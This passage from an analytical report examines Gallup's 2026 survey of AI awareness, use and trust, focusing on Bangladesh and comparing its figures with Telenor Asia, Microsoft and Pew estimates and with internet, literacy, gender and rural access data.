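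Low awareness doesn't always go with low use. Awareness was 24 percentage points lower in Ecuador than in Brazil, but daily use was about the same. Among people who knew about AI, more than a third of Ecuadorians used it every day, compared with less than a quarter of Brazilians.

Gault reports the 43% median as the share of people who used AI daily, which can't be right. That would mean at least 43% of adults used AI every day in 19 countries, but the highest daily figure was Singapore's, at 46%, and Israel and China, also among the heaviest users, reached only 37% and 35%. Gil and Antipov both describe the 43% as people who had ever used AI. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that 57% had never used it, which is consistent with 43% having used it.

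According to the definition Gault obtained from Gallup, a daily user is an employed person who uses AI every day for either work or personal reasons, or a person without a job who uses it every day. This is a much stricter measure than having ever used AI, and confusing the two would make the typical country look far more dependent on AI than it is.

### Feelings and expectations

Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Across the 37 countries, a median of 72% of adults aware of AI reported at least one positive emotion and a median of 41% reported at least one negative emotion, according to Antipov. In a country with both figures, at least 13% of these adults would have reported both kinds. Gallup's abandoned draft question made people choose between hope and worry, so it would not have recorded these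 mixed feelings.

Curiosity was by far the most common emotion, and Gallup appears to have counted it as positive. I'm not sure it should have, since people can be very curious about something that frightens them. Without curiosity, the lead of positive emotions over negative ones would be smaller, and it might disappear in some of the 34 countries. It would probably remain in the countries at the top of the list, since Begeek reports positive emotions at 90% in China, 89% in Singapore and 87% in Kenya.

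Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, suggested to Gault that general distress might partly explain the three exceptions. People who live with a lot of worry or stress may bring some of it to their feelings about AI. He added that Gallup's data can't separate a reaction to AI from a reaction to everything else. Distress seems a more plausible explanation for Palestine than for the United States, where people have also heard many warnings about AI.

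Gallup also asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm the respondent's country. Gil reports that optimists outnumbered pessimists in 29 countries, while Chalfant reports that a majority of aware adults expected a positive effect in only 18. Optimists were therefore the larger group without being a majority in at least 11 countries, where a fair number of people must have given another answer or none.

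Only 34% of Bangladeshis who were aware of AI said it would mostly help their country, which put Bangladesh near the bottom, along with Egypt (35%) and the United States (36%). At the other end were China (93%), Vietnam (91%) and Singapore (77%). Some of the other 66% of aware Bangladeshis may have been undecided or expected little effect either way, so they did not necessarily all expect harm.

Nor do these figures make Bangladesh the least hopeful of the 37. About 358 Bangladeshis would have answered the question, which gives a margin of error of roughly five percentage points before any allowance for weighting and clustering. Bangladesh, Egypt and the United States are effectively tied. RedUSERS also places Malawi below the United States, which Gil does not. Gil may have left Malawi out because only about 120 Malawians would have answered, or RedUSERS may be mistaken. (It gives Singapore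 69% on the same question, where Gil and Begeek both give 77%.)

### Trust in AI's answers

The median share of adults aware of AI who trusted it "completely" or "a lot" to provide accurate information was 36%, and only Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria had majorities who did. Gil reports that in 35 of the 37 countries, more people expected AI to help their country than trusted its accuracy. These views are compatible, since a farmer might expect AI to improve the country's hospitals and still doubt what a chatbot tells him about his crops.

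Trust rose steeply with use. Antipov reports that 45% of daily users in the United States had a high level of trust, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of those who used AI less often and 8% of those who had never used it. RedUSERS reports the same pattern in Bulgaria, where 82% of the most frequent users and 14% of nonusers trusted AI's information, and in China, where the shares were 74% and 30%.

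Diego-Rosell called the direction of cause between AI use and trust the "biggest unanswered question". Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it. Other factors, such as education or a job that involves a lot of writing, could also increase both use and trust. Gallup's plan to repeat the questions won't be enough to answer this by itself, because the World Poll draws a new sample each time. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to see whether trust or use changed first.

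He also pointed out that Gallup measured only one kind of trust. People may believe a chatbot gives correct answers and still worry about their privacy or doubt that the system treats everyone fairly.

About 72% of the Bangladeshis who answered the attitude questions had never used AI. If nonusers in Bangladesh are as distrustful as nonusers in the countries above, that alone will make the national trust figure low. Gault reports that people who used AI more were generally more likely to think it would make the future better, so the small number of users could also account for part of Bangladesh's low 34% on that question. It can't fully explain the result, since the United States has far more users and scored about the same.

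### The "Paradox of the Worried West"

Seven rich Western countries were among the eight most worried. The United States came first, with 74% of aware adults saying AI made them feel worried, followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). Yet Antipov puts average daily use of AI at 29% in these seven countries and 17% in the other 30. Gallup named this combination of high worry and high use the "Paradox of the Worried West".

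A country can have both many daily users of AI and a high level of worry, even though daily users tend to worry less than other people in the same country, if everyone there is more worried to begin with. In Canada 54% of daily users were worried, compared with 72% of less frequent users and 69% of people who had never used AI. The American figures were 68%, 80% and 74%, so American daily users were about as worried as Canadians who had never used AI.

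In both countries, occasional users of AI were the most worried group, more worried than people who had never tried it. This fits poorly with the idea that a little experience with AI reassures people, but the differences are small enough that chance may explain them, especially in Canada.

Gil considers whether people in rich countries worry more because more of them have office jobs that AI could take over. In separate Gallup research, American workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as others to think their job was very likely to disappear within five years. Singapore doesn't fit this theory well, because its people were among the most optimistic in the survey even though the International Monetary Fund estimates that 77% of its workers are highly exposed to AI.

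Diego-Rosell's comment to Gault that the worry "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon" seems premature. One of the eight most worried countries was not in the Western group, negative feelings also outweighed positive ones in Egypt and Palestine, and Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results for Germany or France.

### How the awareness skip affects the attitude results

The attitude figures cover only people who know about AI, so they are lower as shares of all adults. In Singapore, 77% of adults who knew about AI expected it to help their country, which is about 74% of all adults. In Bangladesh, 34% of those who knew about AI expected this, which is about 12% of all adults.

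Multiplying an attitude figure by the awareness rate converts it to a share of all adults. For example, if 60% of aware people in a country were hopeful about AI (an invented number) and 36% of its adults were aware, about 22% of all adults would be both aware and hopeful (0.60 × 0.36). It would be accurate to report that most people there who know about AI are hopeful about it, but false to report that most people are.

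The people who skipped the questions shouldn't count as pessimists either, because the survey recorded no opinion from them and nobody knows what they would think after hearing more about AI. The share of adults who expect AI to help Bangladesh would stay at 12% if none of the people who skipped came to agree, and would rise to about 76% if all of them did.

The skip also makes comparisons between countries less fair. Where few people have heard of AI, those who have are probably younger, better educated and more often online than the rest of the population. In the United States or Singapore, the aware group includes many people with little interest in technology. This difference may make countries with low awareness look more hopeful than they are, though Bangladesh's 34% shows that any such effect doesn't guarantee a hopeful result.

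Comparisons over time have a similar problem. In an invented country of 100 adults, 36 have heard of AI and 12 of those (33%) are hopeful about it. Some years later, another 24 have heard of it, and half of them are hopeful. The published share of hopeful adults among those who have heard of AI rises to 24 out of 60 (40%), although nobody in the original group has changed their mind. When Gallup repeats the survey in Bangladesh, it will be worth checking any change in attitudes against the change in awareness.

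### What Bangladesh's rank means

Bangladesh ranked 34th of the 37 countries, ahead of only Malawi, Afghanistan and Comoros. The ranking is most likely by awareness, but the published figures don't confirm this. Malawi was last on both awareness and use, so its position fits either measure, and the news reports give no percentages for Afghanistan or Comoros. Ranking by use could produce a different order, since Brazil and Ecuador are far apart on awareness but have the same rate of daily use.

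Small gaps between countries may also be due to chance. With samples of this size, that is plausible for any gap of less than about eight percentage points between countries near Bangladesh's level of awareness. A country between roughly 28% and 44% could therefore really be above Bangladesh even if the survey puts it below, or the reverse. Awareness is clearly lower in Malawi, at 12%, and clearly higher in Ecuador and Colombia, at 57%. The press did not report the figures needed to tell whether Bangladesh is really ahead of Afghanistan and Comoros.

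News reports name 23 of the 37 countries in the first batch, including China, Brazil, Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Vietnam, Israel, Bulgaria and the seven worried Western countries. Begeek notes that India, Australia and Malaysia were missing. India's absence matters particularly for Bangladesh, because India is the neighbour Bangladeshis would most naturally compare themselves to. Pakistan, Nepal and Sri Lanka are not among the 23, though they may be among the other 14.

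Gallup had yet to publish results for more than 100 countries. If the total is 140, Bangladesh could rank anywhere from 34th, if every remaining country scores lower, to 137th, if every one scores higher. Neither extreme is plausible. Microsoft's estimates for early 2026 put only 19 of nearly 150 economies below Bangladesh. Those estimates measure AI use, not awareness, and have their own problems, but they suggest that Bangladesh will still rank low once Gallup has published the rest.

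## The Bangladesh figures of November 2026, checked against other measures

When the press reported the Bangladesh figures in November, the interviews behind them were at least three months old. If the share of people who had ever used AI kept growing as fast as Microsoft's estimates for Bangladesh had over the previous year, it would have risen from 10.1% to about 11% by then. That change is much smaller than the survey's margin of error.

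### The ladder in numbers of people

The table gives the number of people in each group, based on the 2022 census. The range for each number allows for sampling error, including the likely effects of weighting and clustering.

| Group | Share | People aged 15 and over | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know about AI | 64.2% | 78 million | 71–85 million |
| Aware nonusers | 25.7% | 31 million | 25–37 million |
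| Had used AI | 10.1% | 12 million | 8–17 million |

Even the low end of the first range is well over half the population. The number of users is much less certain, since the top of its range is about twice the bottom.

If 3% of the sample were unsure or declined to answer, about 28 million people would know about AI but not have used it, and the share of aware people who had used it would be 31% instead of 28%. Sampling error matters more, because only about 358 respondents knew about AI, which gives the 28% a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. That margin is too wide to tell whether Bangladesh differs from Malawi (25%), though both are far below Singapore (82%).

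These figures are national, and awareness and use of AI probably differ a lot between towns and villages. Internet use, at 75.7% in urban areas and 43.6% in rural ones, gives a rough idea of the gap. If AI awareness and use varied in proportion to internet use, about 51% of people in urban areas and 29% in rural areas would know about AI, and about 14% and 8% would have used it. The real gap in use may well be wider, since towns have more than their share of universities and office jobs.

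### What Gallup's figures imply for people with phones, internet or computers

Gallup sampled households, so its figures also limit what a survey of a narrower group should find. Dividing the 10.1% who had used AI by the 53.4% of Bangladeshis who use the internet gives 18.9%, the highest share of internet users who could have used AI if both figures are right. This calculation assumes that everyone who had used AI was also an internet user, which is nearly true by definition. The next table repeats it for other groups, using official shares from the Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics.

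| Group | Share of population | Aware of AI, at most | Had used AI, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 36% | 10% |
| Mobile phone users | 88.4% | 40% | 11% |
| Mobile phone owners | 64.4% | 56% | 16% |
| Internet users (annual survey) | 53.4% | 67% | 19% |
| Internet users (quarterly survey) | 48.9% | 73% | 21% |
| Computer users | 11.3% | 100% | 89% |

The limits are approximate because Gallup surveyed people aged 15 and over, while the bureau's quarterly figure includes children from the age of five. If 60% of people aged 15 and over were online, for instance, at most 17% of internet users in that age group would have used AI.

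The choice of sample can therefore change the result greatly even when AI use stays the same. A survey of computer users could find that 89% had used AI in a country where only 10% of people had.

Telephone surveys raise the figures too, though by less. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and included about 1,000 Bangladeshis. The polling company GeoPoll did most of the interviews by phone, sometimes dialling random numbers and using quotas to get the right mix of ages, genders and education levels. On Gallup's figures, a survey that reached only phone owners would find that up to 16% of them had used AI. Quotas wouldn't fully correct this, because a farmer who owns a phone may know more about AI than a neighbour of the same age and schooling who doesn't.

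More surprisingly, the awareness column shows that about a third of internet users did not know about AI, even if every Bangladeshi who did was online. Combining the lower internet figure with the top of the awareness range reduces that share to 15%.

That is plausible, because many people may use the internet for things like watching videos or calling a relative abroad, which don't require the kind of tool Gallup described. Still, a third is a lot, and some of these people may have known a tool by another name or not recognised the description.

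### Telenor Asia's 96%

Telenor Asia found that 96% of Bangladeshi internet users used AI, nine and a half times Gallup's 10.1%. It is still about five times the 18.9% that Gallup's figure allows among internet users. Telenor Asia's 96% would be about 51% of the whole population, or 47% using the lower internet figure. The difference in sampling frame explains a good part of the gap, but much of it remains.

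Timing can't explain the rest. Telenor Asia published its result in December 2025, before Gallup's interviews began, and the share of people who have ever used AI should only have grown since. Frequency of use can't explain it either, because according to Prothom Alo, the 96% said they "regularly" used AI, a stricter test than having tried it once.

If 51% of Bangladeshis used generative AI, the country would be far ahead of the United States, where Microsoft put use at 31.3% of the working-age population in early 2026. Only 26 economies were above 30%. Telenor Asia found that nearly six in ten internet users used AI every day, which would be about 31% of all Bangladeshis, close to Gallup's figure of 35% for daily use in China. Bangladesh can't plausibly be that close to China in chatbot use, so the 96% must cover a broader kind of AI, an unusual group of people, or both.

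Telenor Asia's 2025 figure for AI use at work, 62%, is one way to test the definition, because an employee who reports using AI at work is more likely to mean a chatbot than a photo filter. If that figure applies to all internet users, about 33% of the population uses AI at work, three times Gallup's figure for any use.

However, it may apply only to respondents with jobs. MEA Tech Watch's *AI Integration in Daily Life Soars Among Bangladeshis, Telenor Study Shows* (2025) is ambiguous about the previous edition's 44%, describing it once as the share who used AI at work and once as a share of workers. If six in ten internet users had jobs, 62% of those with jobs would be about 20% of the population. That is still twice Gallup's figure, so the narrower definition would close much of the gap but probably not all of it.

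Telenor Asia may instead have reached people who use AI more than most internet users do. For 96% to be correct under Gallup's definition, Telenor Asia would have had to draw its sample from a group no larger than 10.5% of the population, or about a fifth of internet users. That 10.5% is close to the share of Bangladeshis who use a computer. A survey that recruited through websites and email could end up with such a group, but only if it missed nearly everyone else online.

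The two explanations account for the difference much better together. If 62% is the share using chatbots, the group could be as large as 16% of the population, or three in ten internet users. An online panel might well over-represent the most connected third of internet users, particularly where many people go online only occasionally. Both results could then be accurate, Telenor Asia's for the people it reached and the broad definition it used, and Gallup's for the country.

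A comparison with richer countries also suggests an unusual sample. MEA Tech Watch reports that mobile internet users in Bangladesh were more likely to use AI at work and in daily activities than those in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. But Gallup found that 79% of all adults in Singapore had used AI, compared with at most about a fifth of internet users in Bangladesh.

Both sides of Telenor Asia's comparison were online, so a difference between online and offline people can't explain this. But an online sample in Singapore, where nearly everyone uses the internet, includes pensioners and people with little interest in technology, while one in Bangladesh may consist largely of students and office workers in Dhaka. People in some countries may also be more inclined to answer yes to survey questions, or may apply the word "AI" to more of what their phones do.

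In the same Telenor Asia survey, eight in ten people expected AI to benefit education, whereas only 34% of the Bangladeshis in Gallup's survey who were aware of AI thought it would mostly help their country. These are different questions, and someone could easily expect AI to help schoolchildren while fearing its effect on jobs.

The respondents also differed, since most of the Bangladeshis in Gallup's sample who had heard of AI had never used it. If 80% of the users in that sample and only 16% of the aware nonusers were hopeful about the country, the overall figure would be 34%. That would be a very large gap, but Gallup found a similar one in Bulgaria on trust in AI's accuracy.

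Gallup may have missed some users. If one in ten of the people who said they did not know about AI had used a chatbot, the overall share who had ever used AI would rise from 10.1% to 16.5%. Even an error that large would put use among internet users at no more than about 31%, less than a third of Telenor Asia's result.

### Microsoft's 7.8%

Gallup's figure is much closer to Microsoft's estimate than to Telenor Asia's. Microsoft estimated that 7.8% of people in Bangladesh used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 9 million people, compared with about 12 million for Gallup's figure. Applying Telenor Asia's percentage to everyone aged 15 and over who is online would give about 62 million.

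Some of the remaining difference comes from age, because Microsoft leaves out people over 64, who make up about 8% of Bangladeshis aged 15 and over. If none of them had used AI, Gallup's figure for Microsoft's age group would be 11%.

The periods also differ slightly. Gallup interviewed people between April and July, mostly in the second quarter, when Microsoft's estimate for Bangladesh would have been about 8.2%. Comparing 8.2% with 11% suggests that about three-quarters of the Bangladeshis who had ever used AI did so during that quarter, and that the rest had stopped or were using it very rarely.

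Three-quarters seems reasonable. In Singapore, 58% of the people who had ever used AI used it every day, so a larger share must have used it at least once in three months. Bangladeshi users probably use AI less often than Singaporean users, but Microsoft counts even a single visit.

The pattern is similar in Pakistan, where Gallup Pakistan found that 15% of people had used AI tools and Microsoft's estimate for the first quarter was 11.4%. In both countries, the survey figure is about 1.3 times Microsoft's. Two unrelated companies ran the surveys and asked different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with both countries having some lapsed users.

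Gallup found that only 3% of Malawians had ever used AI, while Microsoft estimated that 10.9% used it in a single quarter. These figures can't both be right, because chance would move Gallup's by only about two percentage points and the age groups differ too little to explain the gap.

The most likely explanation is that Microsoft's figure for Malawi is only a regional average. Comparing the two sources therefore gives some reason to trust Microsoft's figure for Bangladesh more than its figures for countries that share a regional average.

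The agreement on Bangladesh is useful because Gallup's interviews and Microsoft's logs have so little in common. If Gallup's interviewers explained AI poorly, or Microsoft misjudged phone use, the error would affect only one of the two results. Two online surveys could easily share the same bias, since both would miss people who are offline.

This agreement is limited evidence, though, because Gallup's range for ever-use, 6.5% to 13.7%, is wide enough to fit many different estimates. The two sources also match less well elsewhere. Across the seven worried Western countries, Gallup found average daily use of 29%. Microsoft's estimate for one of them, the United States, was 31.3% for any use during a whole quarter. If both are right, either nearly all American users use AI every day, or Americans are much less likely to use it daily than people in the other six countries.

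Microsoft may therefore underestimate use in rich countries, or Gallup's respondents may overstate it. Either way, the closer match in Bangladesh could partly be luck. For example, Microsoft's minimum score for desktop access could raise Bangladesh's estimate by about as much as other errors lower it.

Still, Telenor Asia's figure is unlikely to be right for the whole country. For that, Gallup and Microsoft would both have to be missing about four in five users.

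### Awareness in Pew's surveys

Checking the 64.2% figure requires another survey, because Microsoft's logs can't measure how many people have heard of AI. The nearest comparison is India, where Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found low awareness, as it did in Kenya.

*India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*, an article by the Indian news site BOOM, reports that 14% of respondents in India had heard or read a lot about AI and 32% a little, for a total of 46%. It calls this both the lowest and the second-lowest level in the survey. The other 54% had heard nothing or gave no answer. At first sight, awareness was about ten percentage points higher in India in 2025 than in Bangladesh in 2026.

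But Pew and Gallup asked different questions. Someone who only faintly remembered the term could tell Pew that they had heard "a little" and might still say no to Gallup.

This could remove the whole difference between the two countries. If everyone in India who had heard a lot about AI said yes to Gallup's question, along with about two-thirds of those who had heard a little, India's awareness would be about 36%, the same as Bangladesh's. If everyone in both groups said yes, it would be 46%.

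Other differences work in the opposite direction. Gallup's description may remind people of a chatbot they have seen but didn't know was AI, so some Indians who told Pew they had heard nothing about AI might tell Gallup they were aware of it. Gallup also asked its question a year later and included people aged 15 to 17, who probably know more about AI than older people do. If these effects were large, India's awareness on Gallup's measure in 2026 would be well above 46%.

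Awareness of AI is probably lower in Bangladesh than in India, but the Pew figures don't show by how much. Microsoft also estimates that AI use is higher in India, at 17.6% against 7.8% in Bangladesh. Gallup's own result for India would be a better comparison than any adjustment to Pew's, because it would come from the same question.

The international medians are no easier to compare. BOOM gives Pew's median for awareness as 81%, the same as Gallup's, but Pew's figure appears to be the sum of its medians for "a lot" and "a little", which may not equal the median of the countries' totals. Pew's 25 countries were also mostly rich or middle-income, while Gallup's 37 included Malawi, Afghanistan and Comoros. If Gallup reached the same median with more poor countries, its question may be easier to say yes to, or AI may have become better known between the two surveys.

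Pew's results for different groups help explain why online surveys find so much more interest in AI. Having heard a lot about AI was more common among young adults, men, people with more education and people who said they were online almost constantly. Telenor Asia's earlier sample in Bangladesh was online, under 65 and probably mostly male, so it leaned towards several of these groups.

Age makes less difference in India than one might expect. BOOM reports that 19% of Indians aged 18 to 34 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% of all adults. If Bangladesh is similar, the people there who don't know about AI can't be mostly old, and must include many young adults.

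Low awareness also makes opinions about AI harder to interpret. According to BOOM, nearly 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the survey. If that is a share of all Indian adults, at least 43% of Indian adults expressed trust in the regulation of something they had not reported hearing even a little about. If it covers only people who had heard of AI, it leaves out more than half the public. Gallup avoids the first problem by not asking unaware people for their opinions, but its opinion results for Bangladesh have the second problem.

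Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries found that more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth. Pew's question measured expectations about AI, so the results can't be used to check Gallup's finding that most Bangladeshis did not know about AI.

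## Why many Bangladeshis may not have heard of AI, and the remedies proposed

The percentages reported for Bangladesh in November are national, so they don't show which people had not heard of AI. Other surveys show who is offline, who lacks a smartphone and who can't read. These groups probably overlap heavily with the 64.2% who had not heard of AI, but they also overlap with each other. A 55-year-old woman in a northern village may be offline, have left school at ten and have no phone of her own, and any of these could be the reason she hasn't heard of AI.

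To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare people who are alike in most respects, such as villagers and townspeople with the same schooling and the same kind of phone. They could do this roughly with Gallup's individual answers, though dividing 1,000 interviews this way would leave few people in each group.

### Internet and smartphone access

The newest official figures on internet use cover January to March 2026, just before Gallup's interviews. According to Naya Diganta's *মুঠোফোন ও নেট ব্যবহার বাড়ছে* (2026), the Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics found that 58.6% of people aged five and over used the internet, up from 53.4% in its 2024–25 survey.

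Even if nobody offline had heard of AI, at least a third of internet users would not know about it if 53.4% of people were online. If 58.6% were online, about four in ten internet users would not know about AI, and people offline would make up less than two-thirds of everyone who did not know about it.

Being offline therefore doesn't fully explain why people haven't heard of AI, though it's probably part of the reason. Chatbots are only available online, and people who are offline miss most of the advertising and conversation about them. They could still hear about AI on television or radio, but only 58.8% of households have a television and 15.1% have a radio.

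The 58.6% figure calls for some caution because the bureau's figure for July to September 2025 was 48.9%, and a rise of nearly ten points in six months is hard to believe. Mobile phone use also appears to have jumped, from about 80% in the quarter The Financial Express describes to 89.5% in early 2026. Nearly every household already had a phone, so the bureau more likely changed how it counts users. The rise of about five points from the 2024–25 survey is more plausible.

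The telecoms regulator's count is much higher, at 135.94 million internet subscribers in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Bangladesh adds over 6 mln internet users in H1* (2026). That is equal to more than three-quarters of the population, but the regulator counts subscriptions, so someone with two SIM cards, or with a phone and home broadband, can appear more than once. The bureau's 58.6% is about 90 million people, or roughly two users for every three subscriptions. Treating each subscription as a person would put less than a quarter of the country offline, compared with about four in ten in the bureau's survey, and would probably understate how far lack of access explains why many Bangladeshis may not have heard of AI.

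Smartphones may matter more for AI awareness than internet access in general. In the 2024–25 survey, 45.3% of people used a smartphone and 33.3% owned one, according to BSS's *Women's digital access rises, but gender gap persists in smartphone ownership* (2026). At least 8% of the population therefore used the internet without using a smartphone. Some of them had computers, but others probably used simpler phones that can open little besides Facebook, and would be less likely to come across a chatbot.

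The 54.7% who did not use a smartphone could account for about 85% of the people who did not know about AI, a much closer match than the offline population. This is only a correlation, and a loose one, because the two surveys are about a year apart and cover different ages. People without smartphones also lack many other things, including money.

In early 2026, 73.4% of households had a smartphone, far more than the share of individuals who used one in the previous survey. Not everyone in these households necessarily uses the phone, which may belong to a father or an older son who takes it to work.

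Cost is the best-documented reason for staying offline. The Business Standard reports that 43.6% of respondents in the 2024–25 survey were unwilling to use internet services because of high prices. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between groups, since respondents gave the reason themselves. But "too expensive" can also mean that the internet doesn't seem worth the price, and people who have never heard of chatbots can't consider them when judging whether it is.

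### Schooling and age

The clearest figures on schooling and AI come from a 2026 survey by Gallup Pakistan, a member of the Gallup International Association, which is separate from the American Gallup. CW Pakistan reports that 15% of Pakistanis in the survey had used AI tools, with rates of 8% among people with less education and 52% among people with more. If those two groups covered everyone surveyed, the more educated group was only about 16% of respondents but more than half of AI users.

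CW Pakistan confuses people who don't use AI with people who haven't heard of it, and the difference matters when choosing a remedy. A publicity campaign could help people who have never heard of chatbots, but it would do little for someone who knows about ChatGPT and can't afford mobile data.

Schooling could affect both awareness and use directly, since chatbots mostly work through reading and writing. But educated Pakistanis are also richer, more often online, and more likely to have office jobs or know English. The gap between 8% and 52% includes the effects of all these advantages, and the published figures can't show how much of it would remain among people with the same income and phone.

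Schooling also doesn't easily explain why Bangladesh is behind Pakistan. If each education group in Bangladesh used AI at the Pakistani rate, the national figure of 10.1% would mean that only about 5% of Bangladeshis were in the more educated group. The real share is almost certainly higher, and Bangladesh has a higher literacy rate than Pakistan. But sampling error may explain much of this mismatch. If national use were actually 13.7%, the top of Gallup's likely range, the more educated group could be about 13% of the population, close to the Pakistani share.

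Illiteracy is a more basic obstacle. The bureau's Literacy Assessment Survey of 2023 found that about 40% of Bangladeshi adults were illiterate and that nearly half of children aged 7 to 14 could not read and understand a simple story. These figures appear in *Bangladesh's AI push sparks concerns over rising crime* (2026), an account by the Indian news agency IANS of an opinion piece in the Bangladeshi newspaper Daily Sun. The figure for children is less alarming than it sounds because it includes seven-year-olds, who have only just started school.

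Even if none of the illiterate adults knew about AI, about 24% of the population could read and still didn't know about it. Illiteracy and lack of internet access also overlap, so their effects can't be added together. And people who can't read can still hear about AI on television or from a grandchild.

Schools are reaching more children than they once did. *Bangladesh achieves 90% primary completion, lags in higher secondary schooling* (bdnews24.com, 2026) describes a UNESCO report from November, which found that 90% of children complete primary school but that the country lags at the higher secondary level. Higher secondary students write longer essays and prepare for university, so they have more reason to try a chatbot. The 90% figure covers recent pupils, but many people in Gallup's sample left school decades ago.

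Age differences in AI use were also large in Pakistan. Gallup Pakistan found that 26% of people under 30 had used AI tools, compared with 10% of those aged 30 to 39, 8% of those in their forties and 7% of those in their fifties. The sharp drop at about 30 fits better with students and young jobseekers using AI for coursework and applications than with people finding new technology harder as they get older, which would probably cause a more gradual decline.

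Younger Pakistanis also have more schooling on average, so the age and education gaps partly overlap. Nearly three-quarters of Pakistanis under 30 had not used AI. If Bangladesh is similar, its many young people won't bring national AI use close to Singapore's just by growing older, though each new group of students should raise it a little.

### Women and men

In the bureau's 2024–25 survey, 56.6% of men and boys used the internet, compared with 50.2% of women and girls. The gap in phone ownership was wider (70.0% and 58.9%), according to BSS.

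The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, has reported a much larger gap in Bangladesh. Dhaka Tribune's *Bangladesh tops Asia with 40% gender gap in mobile internet usage* gives the GSMA's figure, from a 2023 survey of about 1,000 adults, that women were 40% less likely than men to use mobile internet. In populations of equal size, that means 60 women use it for every 100 men. The Daily Star adds that women were 43% less likely than men to own a smartphone.

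By the same calculation, the bureau's figures give a gap of only 11%. Some of the difference may come from age, because the GSMA surveyed adults aged 18 and over, while the bureau included children, among whom the gap may be small. The bureau also covered about 264,000 households and counted all internet use, not only use on phones. The gap may also have narrowed since 2023. According to the Pakistani business magazine Profit (2026), Pakistan's gap fell from 38% in that year's survey to 8% in 2025, when 53% of women and 58% of men used mobile internet.

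GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap across South Asia fell from 66% in 2017 to 25% in 2025. The share of South Asian women using mobile internet rose from 17% to 51% over the same period. The bureau's 11% is therefore low for the region but not implausible.

How much equal access could raise awareness of AI depends on the size of the gap between men and women. If awareness were proportional to internet use, the bureau's figures would imply that about 38% of men and 34% of women knew about AI. Raising women to the men's level would add only two percentage points to the national figure. If the gap were 40%, the shares would be about 45% and 27%, and closing it would add nine points. In both cases, most Bangladeshis would still not know about AI.

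Regions differ at least as much as women and men do. The table gives the percentage of women in each of Bangladesh's eight divisions who owned a phone, owned a smartphone or used one.

| Division | Owned a mobile phone | Owned a smartphone | Used a smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattogram | 64% | 40% | 56% |
| Dhaka | 66% | 34% | 50% |
| Khulna | 60% | 23% | 41% |
| Sylhet | 52% | 22% | 33% |
| Barishal | 57% | 20% | 29% |
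| Rajshahi | 55% | 19% | 29% |
| Mymensingh | 51% | 13% | 27% |
| Rangpur | 53% | 10% | 22% |

Women in Rangpur, in the far north, were a quarter as likely to own a smartphone as women in Chattogram, in the south-east. About 32% of men in Rangpur owned one, which was 22 percentage points higher than the share of women there but slightly lower than the share of women in Dhaka.

In every division, many women used a smartphone that belonged to someone else. A shared phone is enough for a video call but less suited to trying out a chatbot, especially if the owner is waiting for it or can read the conversation afterwards. The bureau notes that ownership affects privacy and independence. Many women in Chattogram who used a smartphone had their own, but the available figures don't show whether they knew more about AI than women elsewhere.

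A survey of young adults in lower-income countries suggests that the gender gap in knowledge of AI could be wider than the gap in internet use. In allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026), Barford, Mugeere and Occhini report that 38% of young men and 23% of young women said they knew "a lot" about AI. The researchers think part of this difference comes from men's greater confidence in describing their own skills. The survey included India and Nepal but not Bangladesh.

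### Rural residence

In the 2024–25 survey, internet use was 32.1 percentage points higher in urban areas than in rural ones, a much larger gap than the one between women and men. The Financial Express reports a smaller urban-rural gap in smartphones, which 81% of urban households and 69% of rural ones had in the third quarter of 2025. Many rural families therefore have a device that can run a chatbot, even though fewer than half of rural people go online. Weak signals, expensive data and large families sharing one phone may explain part of this.

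Among districts, internet use is highest in Dhaka and lowest in Panchagarh, at the country's northern tip. Computer use is also highest in Dhaka, but lowest in neighbouring Thakurgaon, according to Hasan. Smartphone ownership, however, is highest in Feni, Cumilla and Chattogram. These districts send abroad many workers, whose families may have bought smartphones mainly to keep in touch. If so, owning a smartphone there may be a weaker indicator of someone's chances of coming across AI than it is in Dhaka, with its universities and offices.

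Living in a village can limit awareness of AI directly, because fewer people nearby use it and can show it to others. Villagers also tend to have less money and schooling, which would limit their awareness wherever they lived. If money and schooling matter much more than location, a new mobile tower will add fewer AI users than the raw urban–rural gap suggests.

The disadvantages also reinforce each other. Across low- and middle-income countries, the gender gap in mobile internet use tends to be two to three times wider in rural areas than in towns, according to a GSMA press release in AAP's *810 million women still not using mobile internet*. The GSMA says the main barriers are affordability, chiefly of handsets, followed by literacy and digital skills. The low smartphone figures for women in Bangladesh outside Dhaka and Chattogram fit this pattern.

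### The quality of AI in Bangla

There is much less evidence on language. Some of the young people in Barford, Mugeere and Occhini's survey complained that AI tools worked badly in their languages. A Ugandan said that AI could barely handle Luganda spelling and grammar, and a student in Zimbabwe pointed out that developers train the tools on major world languages, which do not include Shona.

Bangla has far more written text for models to learn from than Shona or Luganda, and well over 200 million speakers, compared with around 14 million for Shona. AI tools therefore probably work considerably better in Bangla than in either of those languages, though they may still do worse than in English, particularly with regional dialects such as those of Sylhet and Chattogram.

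Chatbots' poor Bangla would better explain low use than low awareness, because people have to know about a chatbot before they can find out that it writes their language badly. Poor Bangla might discourage some of the roughly 31 million people who have heard of AI but don't use it, or lead people who have tried AI once to give up. It could reduce awareness only indirectly, by making disappointed users less likely to recommend a tool to friends.

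How well an AI tool handles spoken Bangla could matter more than how well it handles written Bangla, since speech would let people who can't read use it. They would still need to hear about the tool and have access to a phone that runs it.

Two-thirds of Barford, Mugeere and Occhini's 1,864 young respondents used AI every day, although more than half in every African country except Nigeria said that high data costs limited their access. With so many daily users, the sample can't be typical of young people in poor countries, but it does show that expensive data and poor local-language tools don't stop everyone who already knows about AI.

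### Wider access

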